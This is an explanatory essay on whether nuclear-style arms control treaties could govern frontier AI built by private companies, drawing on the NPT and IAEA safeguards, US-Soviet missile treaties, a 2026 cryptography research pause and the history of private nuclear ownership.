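# Arms Control Treaties and Privately Built Frontier AI

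## Arms control treaties and the companies that build frontier AI

An arms control treaty is an agreement in which countries promise one another to limit or give up a kind of weapon, or to keep a dangerous technology in peaceful use. Governments have made such treaties about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some people now want one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) recount that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had both proposed an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Afina and Lewis argue against the idea, and no such agency exists yet.

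Treaties put duties on states, but private companies build most frontier AI. A government that agrees to scrap missiles can order its own army to scrap them. To carry out an AI treaty, it would need compliance from firms that it does not own, whose work it may only partly understand, and which can do some of that work abroad. This mismatch might defeat a treaty, or it might only mean that the treaty needs more supporting laws and institutions. Judging which is the case requires knowing how treaties bind anyone and where the companies and their computers are.

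### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so an agreement called a "convention" or a "protocol" is just as binding. A state is a party once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it.

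A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, formally telling the other states that it accepts the duties. In many countries the legislature has to approve the treaty before ratification. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has a weaker duty, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that missed the signing can accede, which has the same effect as ratifying. A treaty also has its own conditions for taking effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, took effect only after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it.

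Some arms control treaties are signed but never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a cap on missiles and bombers, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate not to take up the treaty. It never entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Both governments still promised to keep to its terms, but in 1986 President Reagan announced that he would base decisions on the Soviet threat instead.

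Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Consent to an obligation must be express and in writing. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. A treaty rule can still bind states that never joined if it becomes custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, for example, but American officials treat many of its provisions as custom. A new limit on AI training would have no such practice behind it, so at first it would bind only the states that joined it.

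A state can also withdraw its consent. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, and it must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November of that year that members of Iran's parliament were discussing withdrawal.

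A company cannot sign or ratify a treaty between states, and the Vienna Convention has no rule on how such a treaty might bind one. The usual design is therefore a state-centric treaty, which places duties only on states and affects a company through whichever state has authority over it. Under the convention, a treaty binds each party across its entire territory, including private land and factories, unless the parties agree otherwise. It also bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to comply. If a government promised that nobody on its soil would train a certain kind of model, and its courts then struck down the law it needed to stop a company, the other parties could still hold it in breach.

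### Three kinds of agreement

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to give such weapons to anyone or help others get them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the accounting, reporting and inspection by which an outside body checks that civil nuclear material is not going into weapons. Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), applies safeguards to all such material in peaceful nuclear activities within the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere," regardless of who owns the material. The same article bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or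 equipment specially made to process it, to a non-nuclear state for peaceful use unless the material is under safeguards.

The outside body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957. Its inspectors visit sites, take samples, and leave behind cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material while they were away. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, with nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to its figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). By the IAEA's count, its work in 2024 covered over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Private firms run some of them. *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), an article by an IAEA safeguards evaluator, describes plans for an evening about how industry works with inspectors,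 to be held at the agency's symposium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot punish violators itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened with Iran. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors followed up and found Iran in violation. The agency's 35-state board referred the matter to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. After years of negotiation, Iran agreed in 2015 to accept limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance. Inspection mattered at every stage, but the first tip came from outside the inspection system, and the outcome depended on what powerful states chose to do.

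Agreements between Washington and Moscow have worked differently. They limit weapons that the two governments own, and each side checks the other. In 1972, SALT I froze the building of new missile silos. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required both countries to eliminate all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and together they destroyed 2,692. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how some thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched the trucks leaving it. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, outside a plant owned by Hercules, a private contractor. A private company was therefore subject to foreign inspection, but it was building weapons for a government that had agreed to let the inspectors in.

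New START, the last treaty in this line, took effect in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. On one type of visit, inspectors picked a single missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not reply, and New START expired on February 5, 2026.

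Nothing has replaced it. On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). One obstacle, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), is that China has less reason to accept a cap because it has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. An AI treaty would need the same governments to agree at a time when they have no limits in force on their largest nuclear arsenals. This difficulty is separate from the question of private ownership, since it would remain even if states owned every AI laboratory.

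The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, monitors the destruction and carries out routine inspections, including at private chemical plants. A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it chooses. Relying on states to make accusations is a weakness, since they tend not to request these inspections when a great power protects the suspect, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note. Syria used chemical weapons while a member and did not comply with inspections. The other members responded by suspending some of its rights, as Wasil and colleagues report.

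The kind of inspection states choose is closely tied to how many of them take part. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of the arrangements. In treaties among many states, an international institution carried out inspections in 47 percent of the arrangements, about ten times the share in two-state treaties. A US-Chinese deal on AI might therefore look like New START, with each government's inspectors visiting sites in the other country, while a wider treaty would more likely have its own inspectorate. In both cases, companies would own most of the sites.

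### Who builds frontier AI, and where

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three companies based in California: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Elon Musk's SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, also train very large models. In China the leading developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, both in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI in Beijing. Other countries have serious developers, such as Mistral in France, but nearly every frontier company is in the United States or China. A treaty without those two countries would leave out most of the companies it was meant to cover, however many others joined.

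A company's home state is the country where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. These are usually the same country, but Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, runs its business from Hangzhou, and has shares trading in New York and Hong Kong. A company's staff can also work outside its home state. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

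The computers used to build frontier AI are spread more widely than the people who build it. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips running together in data centers. Google owns data centers on several continents. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so the developer and the owner of the data center are often different firms. They can also be under different governments. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a large data center project in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati company. Nvidia, a California company, designs many of the best chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of those, largely in Taiwan.

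Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model. A company that keeps its weights secret may still store copies in several countries to serve customers quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, and once weights are published, no one can list everywhere they are stored. Users may be anywhere with an internet connection, whatever the company's terms of service.

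An invented example, the A-B-C case, distinguishes these places. A company incorporated in State A, with its offices and engineers there, rents a data center in State B from a local owner and trains a model there remotely. When training ends, the weights are on disks in State B. The company copies them to State A and sells access to the model worldwide. Someone then uses the model to break into the computers of a hospital in State C, and patients die. None of the three governments built or ordered the model, and perhaps none knew what it could do.

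State A can question the company's directors and fine the company. State B can send an inspector into the building or have its electricity cut off. The victims and much of the evidence are in State C, but its government may have little power over the company beyond shutting it out of the local market.

Suppose a treaty in which each party promises that nobody under its authority will train a model above a certain size without an outside safety check. If A and C join and B does not, B has no duty under the treaty, even though the training happens there. A has a duty, but its scope depends on the drafting. If A promised only to control what happens on its own territory, the promise does not cover the company's work in B. If the treaty uses the NPT's wording about activities under a state's jurisdiction or control anywhere, A may be responsible for that work. If only C joins, it gains no treaty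 claim against A or B.

People who think a treaty could still work see several possible remedies. States could pass national implementing laws, which turn their treaty duties into duties on people and companies. They could make it unlawful to train or offer a frontier model without a license, which a regulator could withdraw. States with large markets, or with control over the supply of advanced chips, could deny access to companies and countries that stay outside the rules. The treaty, or a body it creates, could also place duties on companies directly, without national laws.

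## The argument that the treaties do not fit, premise by premise

Those remedies all answer a single argument, that arms control depends on governments owning the thing they promise to limit. In steps, it runs:

1. Arms control treaties bind states.
2. They work because the state owns or runs the dangerous capability.
3. Private companies in several countries own and run frontier AI.
4. A state's promise therefore does not deliver control of frontier AI.

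These steps are a reconstruction of the argument. Critics of nuclear-style treaties for AI tend not to present them in this order, and several reach much the same conclusion for reasons that have little to do with who owns the models.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, emphasizes ownership most. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) he suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, more than between East and West or between rich and poor countries. He compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, the British trading firm that by his account controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. He also thinks that bodies like the UN are often ill-suited to private participants, and often vehemently opposed to them. His example is the General Assembly's first resolution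 on regulating AI, a nonbinding text from March 2024. It called on states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" not to use AI systems that put human rights at undue risk, and a few paragraphs later encouraged the private sector to obey the law.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) make a more practical case in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how behind advanced AI. In 2023, firms built 51 notable models and governments built two. A whole industry would therefore stand to profit from loopholes in any strict rules. Klyman and Piliero cite Nvidia, which they say repeatedly got around American export controls on chips.

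Other well-known critics give reasons other than private ownership. Afina and Lewis argue that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can measure, while AI is mostly software. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states act together against a danger only once they agree that it is credible and what it consists of, and in 2023 he saw no such agreement about AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, gives three reasons: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it needs no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium, and its strategic value grows gradually.

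The alternatives these critics propose are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments cannot control companies. Afina and Lewis favor something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a drug. AI Frontiers recommends the same agency as a model, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Drug makers are private, and so are many airlines. Both pieces are arguments against copying the nuclear system, but neither supports the claim that private ownership prevents a treaty from working.

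### Treaties bind states

This premise is true of the usual treaty, but a state can also make promises about companies. Klyman and Piliero, who stress how much control over AI governments have lost, propose an arrangement for AI similar to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes countries responsible for what their commercial operators do in space. If other states held a country responsible for a catastrophe that one of its companies caused, its government would have a reason to supervise the company beforehand.

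Klyman and Piliero also describe agreements about governments' own behavior. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that their governments would not use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means. An American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea restricted how warships behaved near each other and required notice of dangerous maneuvers. Klyman and Piliero propose that Washington and Beijing agree to limit their use of AI in influence operations, and they suggest that states could also notify each other of AI incidents or large training runs. Governments that run their own influence operations could limit them with little help from companies, but they would depend heavily on companies to give notice of training runs, because companies do the training.

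Holding a government responsible gives it a motive to act, but it must also be able to find out what the company is doing and stop it. A promise about the state's own conduct covers even less. In the A-B-C case, where someone uses a private company's model to attack a hospital, all three governments could keep such a promise and the patients would still die. So although treaties bind states, the outcome depends on how much power states have over companies.

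### State ownership as the reason treaties work

The claim fits the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow well, since the two governments owned the missiles. But private firms run some of the civil nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, so the claim is a poor fit for those inspections.

The critics' own account of nuclear control also weakens their argument about ownership. AI Frontiers describes the nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel in which suppliers let some countries have nuclear material for energy and deny it to others that want weapons. Such a cartel works when its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Afina and Lewis likewise credit the scarce and traceable material. State ownership could have helped too, but crediting the material leaves less of the success for ownership to explain.

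A narrower version of the claim holds. Private operators handled fuel and reactors, while governments kept the bombs. Klyman and Piliero point out that a power plant can run without the two steps that matter most for a weapon, enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this separation. AI has no such separation. A system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so a company with an ordinary commercial product may hold the dangerous capability.

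That is a real difference, and a treaty drafter would have to address it. But most of the difficulty arises because one system has both harmless and harmful uses. Inspectors would have the same trouble separating those uses if the model belonged to a government laboratory.

### Private companies in several countries

The figures behind this premise show that industry dominates AI development, and nothing since they were compiled has reversed that. According to Chesterman's 2025 draft of *Silicon Sovereigns*, by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models on a list kept at Stanford University. In 2021 industry's models were on average 29 times larger than those of universities, and Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defense academic research in AI. Two decades ago about a fifth of new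 PhDs in AI went into industry; now about 70 percent do.

The phrase "several countries" is easier to dispute. Klyman and Piliero's description of AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries is true of AI in general, but the frontier is much more concentrated in the United States and China. By their own figures, these two countries controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power in 2024, and they conclude that Washington and Beijing are in a position to decide what controls advanced AI should have. A treaty between two governments with a handful of companies each would be awkward, but far less difficult than one among tens of countries.

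"Private" also means different things in the two places. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts that between 2020 and 2023 the Chinese government broke up some of its technology companies and wiped trillions of dollars off their market value. Alibaba was divided into six new entities. Chesterman doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such costs. He concedes in his draft that some authoritarian governments co-opt technology companies, but says this typically means farming out government functions or using other people's tools for surveillance and repression. The breakup of Alibaba looks like a stronger form of state control than that.

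A Chinese promise might therefore deliver more control over Chinese laboratories than an American promise would over American ones. But a government that can punish a company may still not know what is happening inside its training runs. A government that can order its companies to stop can also order them to continue in secret, which would worry the other parties to a treaty more than a company that disobeyed its government would.

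### From private ownership to lost control

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because governments can control companies they do not own. They ground airlines' planes, close banks and take drugs off the market. The argument needs a further premise, that states cannot effectively control what private AI companies do.

Of the critics, Chesterman comes closest to defending it. He writes that companies' lawyers have badly outmatched the government's in antitrust and intellectual property cases, and that states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws for fear of losing an advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. He also writes that users would like AI companies to behave well but have no leverage over them, while the companies could limit themselves but have no interest in doing so at the expense of profit.

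Some of these complaints are about governments that try to regulate and fail, and others are about governments that do not try. Only the first kind supports the missing premise, because a state that declines to regulate for fear of falling behind may still be able to.

The American evidence has also changed since Chesterman's January 2026 essay, in which he saw no appetite for confronting the technology companies. In June the US government issued a directive to halt foreign use of two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The same month Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticized President Trump's new executive order on AI for resting on broad presidential discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Heath worries that the government has too few checks on its power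 over AI companies, which is nearly the reverse of Chesterman's concern.

### What would remain if governments owned the laboratories

If the United States and China took over every frontier laboratory, much as Britain took over the East India Company's territories and armies in 1858, some of the difficulties that critics raise would remain unchanged. Private ownership therefore does not explain those difficulties.

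Model weights are equally easy to copy whether they belong to Google or to the Pentagon. Klyman and Piliero observe that it is relatively easy to notice when reactors, centrifuges and scientists move across a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply strip out the model's protections by training it a little further on dangerous data. At most, public ownership might reduce the commercial reasons for releasing weights.

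AI's value would also still increase gradually with its capability, whoever built it. AI Frontiers points out that even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity, where better versions bring more benefit. A nuclear treaty therefore has a natural line between having no weapons and having one. An AI treaty has to set a limit somewhere on a continuous range of capability, and each party will have reasons to want it a little higher. The commentary allows that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give its first owner a lasting lead and make AI more like nuclear weapons. This would also be true whether the owner was a company or a state.

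Stewart's condition, that governments must first agree on the threat, does not depend on who owns the laboratories either. The evidence of danger is stronger than when he wrote in 2023, but state ownership would not make the US and Chinese governments interpret it the same way.

AI Frontiers considers chips the nearest thing AI has to plutonium, because TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But AI Frontiers doubts that the similarity will last, citing large-scale smuggling into China, the chance that Chinese firms will catch up, and software improvements that reduce the number of chips needed. Private sellers who profit from evading the rules make smuggling worse. Chinese competition and better software would be problems under any form of ownership.

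### Four gaps

Private ownership does add four ways in which a state's promise can fail to reach the company. The A-B-C case, in which a company from State A trains its model in State B, can illustrate each.

A legal gap exists when the treaty's duty does not cover the company. If State A's promise applies only within its own borders, State A breaks no rule by ignoring the training in State B.

In a knowledge gap, the state does not know enough about what the company is doing to vouch for it. State A might have a strict law that covers its companies everywhere and still not know that the new model can break into hospital computers. Its officials would tell the other parties in good faith that there was no problem.

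In a territorial gap, the company can move its work to another state or divide it among several, including states outside the treaty. Even if State A has a good law and well-informed inspectors, the company could transfer its engineers and incorporation to State B.

In a political gap, the state could restrain the company but does not want to, because it believes the company's model will keep the country ahead of a rival. The necessary law exists, the inspectors know what the model can do, and the company cannot avoid the law by moving abroad.

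Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. A statute with heavy fines addresses the legal gap but does not make a government willing to enforce it. Inspectors help a state learn what developers are doing but do not stop them from moving abroad. Nationalization would immediately close the legal gap and most of the territorial one, because civil servants cannot easily move a government laboratory abroad. It might well widen the political gap, since the government would then be giving up a capability of its own under a treaty. People who claim that treaties "do not fit" private AI usually do not specify which gap they mean, though whether a remedy exists depends on the gap.

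### The cryptography pause of 2026

A recent American episode illustrates the differences between the gaps. Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, protects bank transfers, messages and most other internet traffic. In 2026, frontier models became good enough at mathematics to find flaws in cryptography.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the Trump administration and the leading laboratories began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not tell whether all of them had. A day later, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo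 News, 2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed people who said all three had paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

On December 5, the day before VandeHei's article appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the flaws to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will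 not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

No treaty covers this research. Neither VandeHei nor the Reuters report names a statute behind the request, and Reuters could not determine whether the further rules the NSA was considering would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. The proposals include government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, which the US government often requires of contractors but has rarely used to restrict theoretical science. If the unnamed sources are right, three of the world's most powerful AI companies stopped a promising line of research because an agency asked them to, even though no treaty or cited statute required it.

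Part of the explanation may be that the companies agreed. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the power to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. The administration also had leverage. According to VandeHei, it has rejected or pulled back several models, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime." *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished government framework for approving models. A company that hopes to release its next model has good reason to oblige the officials who will review it, whether or not the law requires it.

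The government learned of the danger mainly because the companies told it, which closed the knowledge gap on this one subject. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models for such dangers, so the NSA could presumably judge what it was shown. But the NSA might have found out much later if the companies had kept quiet about these unreleased models, and a less candid company could reopen the gap.

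The request did not close the territorial gap, because the three companies are American and it had no force over laboratories in Hangzhou or Beijing. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Reuters, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the unnamed sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the work. The companies guard their own results. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that this kind of protection should be a national security responsibility rather than a business decision left to companies.

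The government closed the political gap because it was pursuing its own interest, which is why Altman called encryption a bit of a special case. An arms control treaty would need a different kind of willingness. One rule under consideration would give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and the agency is not proposing to give up results it wants to see first. It is much easier for Washington to restrain a company to keep a secret from China than to restrain it because China has promised to restrain its own companies.

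The episode is therefore strong evidence that a state can control AI companies it does not own, but weaker evidence that it could keep a treaty this way. Informal pressure worked for a few months on three companies in one country, whose chiefs accepted the government's authority on the subject. Reuters' sources say researchers at the companies are already frustrated, and nobody knows what would have happened if one company had refused and gone to court. In the 1990s, the American government tried to impose formal controls on the use and export of many advanced encryption programs and ultimately failed.

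A treaty partner would also need evidence that the research had stopped. If Washington had promised Beijing a halt in October, China's evidence in early December would have been press reports from anonymous sources and a company statement that didn't mention a pause. The unpublished framework for approving models would help little. It could also make verification harder if it bars companies from sharing their models with other governments, which Conner lists as an open question.

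## Private companies inside the nuclear regime

Nuclear inspection is the longest-running attempt to give treaty partners that kind of evidence. Much of it takes place on private property, so it is a good test of the claim that arms control works because the state owns the dangerous capability. The United States has tried civil nuclear power with and without government ownership.

### How the United States gave up its monopoly

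The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a government monopoly in the United States. A new Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's plutonium and enriched uranium and the plants that made them, and no company could own a reactor. That same year, the United States also proposed international ownership of the most dangerous nuclear activities.

A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let licensed companies build and run reactors. But the US Congress kept all "special nuclear material," the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium, under government ownership. For the next ten years, utilities could own a reactor but not its fuel, which they leased from the government.

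Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) said that requiring government ownership was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry. He added that the government would keep the control it needed to meet its responsibilities at home and abroad.

The amendments put the same idea into law. According to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal law, Congress deleted its earlier finding that government title to the material was essential to the common defense and security, and extended the act's policy to material "whether owned by the Government or others." It also added a new aim, to preserve the government's ability to make and enforce agreements with other nations on nuclear material and weapons. So four years before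 the NPT opened for signature, Congress had decided that a country could sell its nuclear fuel to companies and still keep its promises about that fuel.

Private nuclear companies are now common. Constellation Energy, a listed company, runs the largest fleet of reactors in the United States. Kansai Electric Power, also investor-owned, runs reactors in Japan, and Cameco, a listed Canadian company, mines uranium and makes reactor fuel. The IAEA applies safeguards throughout the civil nuclear industries of Japan and Canada. State companies still dominate in France, Russia and China.

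At Urenco, governments share ownership of a dangerous technology with private companies. Urenco enriches uranium in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The British and Dutch governments have long held a third of the company each, and German utilities the remaining third. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that splits easily, to around 5 percent for most power reactors and around 90 percent for a bomb, and the same kind of machine can do both. Part of this capability is in Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects it.

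### From a private plant to the IAEA

Only the IAEA and the state are parties to a safeguards agreement, so strictly speaking, a company cannot violate one. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) nonetheless describes the IAEA as one of the bodies that make sure companies are not violating international agreements. A safeguards agreement affects companies through a series of steps, which the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out as a model for countries without nuclear weapons.

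A state that promises to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities must run a national system to account for and control that material. The IAEA's reasoning is that a national organization in each country should, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards. This organization is usually a regulator with legal power over plant operators.

Before material arrives at a new plant, the government gives the agency a description of the building, its purpose, its capacity and the route the material will take. The agency uses this to divide the plant into "material balance areas," zones where someone can measure everything that enters or leaves. If a step involves a trade secret, the government can ask for a special area around it. Inspectors then measure what goes in and out without needing to see how the step works.

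The operator keeps accounts of every change in its stock, along with operating records that show how it took its measurements, and it must hold on to both for at least five years. The government uses these records to write its reports to the agency. It reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, and it sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical count. The central calculation is simple:

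Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200 and ships 150, its books should show 1,050. If a count finds 1,048, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. That could be theft or ordinary measurement error, so the IAEA has to state how accurate the figure is. At a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium, measurement error alone can exceed the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency uses cameras and seals partly for this reason.

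Finally, inspectors visit the plant to compare the government's reports with the company's records and take their own measurements. On a routine visit, they may go only to places agreed in advance. If the government's explanations do not satisfy the agency, the agency can seek a special inspection, but it must consult the government first. A dispute over access can go to the agency's board. The government can also object to a particular inspector, though the board may intervene if the government repeatedly refuses inspectors.

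American rules set out what a company must do when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980), in its June 2026 version, the IAEA's notice of a visit goes to the State Department and then to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants and notifies the company in writing. The company may not admit anyone whose credentials the NRC has not confirmed, and if such a person claims to be an IAEA inspector, it must telephone within an hour. An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors throughout the visit, and the company must let them examine its records and watch its measurements.

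The burden on companies is modest. The NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations* estimates the paperwork at 3,234 hours and about $1 million a year for all the companies concerned, excluding forms counted under other rules. Most of those hours go to record-keeping, which takes 780 hours a year at each of four plants. A company can also ask to keep a sensitive document on its own site, where inspectors may read it but not take it away.

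The IAEA never gives the company orders during this process. The company obeys its national regulator, which has far more power over it than the IAEA does. This closes the legal gap for a private plant in a country that takes its duties seriously. The knowledge gap is also much smaller, because inspectors do not have to trust the company's or the government's figures.

### What the nuclear powers agreed to

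The NPT requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, but the United States accepted some anyway, largely for commercial reasons. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community complained during the 1967 treaty negotiations that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem.

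Negotiators failed to agree on a treaty clause that would also bind the nuclear powers. On December 2, 1967, President Johnson offered instead to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance." Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department credits the two offers with helping to win over the big industrial countries, including Japan and West Germany.

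Inspecting every plant that the United States and Britain offered would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear states combined. Australia suggested reserving full inspections for plants with advanced designs or strong foreign competitors, and that became the practice. When the American agreement took effect in 1980, the United States submitted a list of more than 200 plants. The IAEA began with two commercial reactors and one commercial fuel factory. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American factory that made fuel for power reactors, some for inspection and others only for reporting. It also had to treat similar American companies equally.

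Much less is under inspection now. According to the NRC, four of 256 eligible licensees are selected, and a selected licensee may have to report without being inspected. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) lists the places under safeguards in 2022: one storage facility in the United States, and a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China. China's agreement has been in force since 1989, according to the IAEA. All five nuclear-weapon states also have an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information. In most countries it also gives inspectors access to more places, but the Chinese and Russian versions do not.

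These agreements also require less than those of other countries. The United States decides which plants are eligible, can remove one from the list if it becomes important to national security, and can move material from an inspected plant to one that is not inspected. Britain's agreement, which the UK government (2018) renewed when it left the European system, also allows exclusions for national security. The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 on the five nuclear-weapon states covered only the material in "selected facilities." It could not have concluded that all their civil material was in peaceful use, because it had not checked all of that material.

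In the nuclear system, the heaviest inspection falls on countries that renounced nuclear weapons. Nearly all the frontier AI companies are in the United States and China, so an AI treaty would have to focus inspection on the two countries with the most to hide from each other. The IAEA's long experience in Japanese and Canadian plants shows that private companies can operate under inspection, but it is much weaker evidence that Washington or Beijing would let an international agency into every important data center on its soil. The missile treaties are a better precedent for that, at least on the American side, although their inspectors came from the other party to the treaty, not from an international agency.

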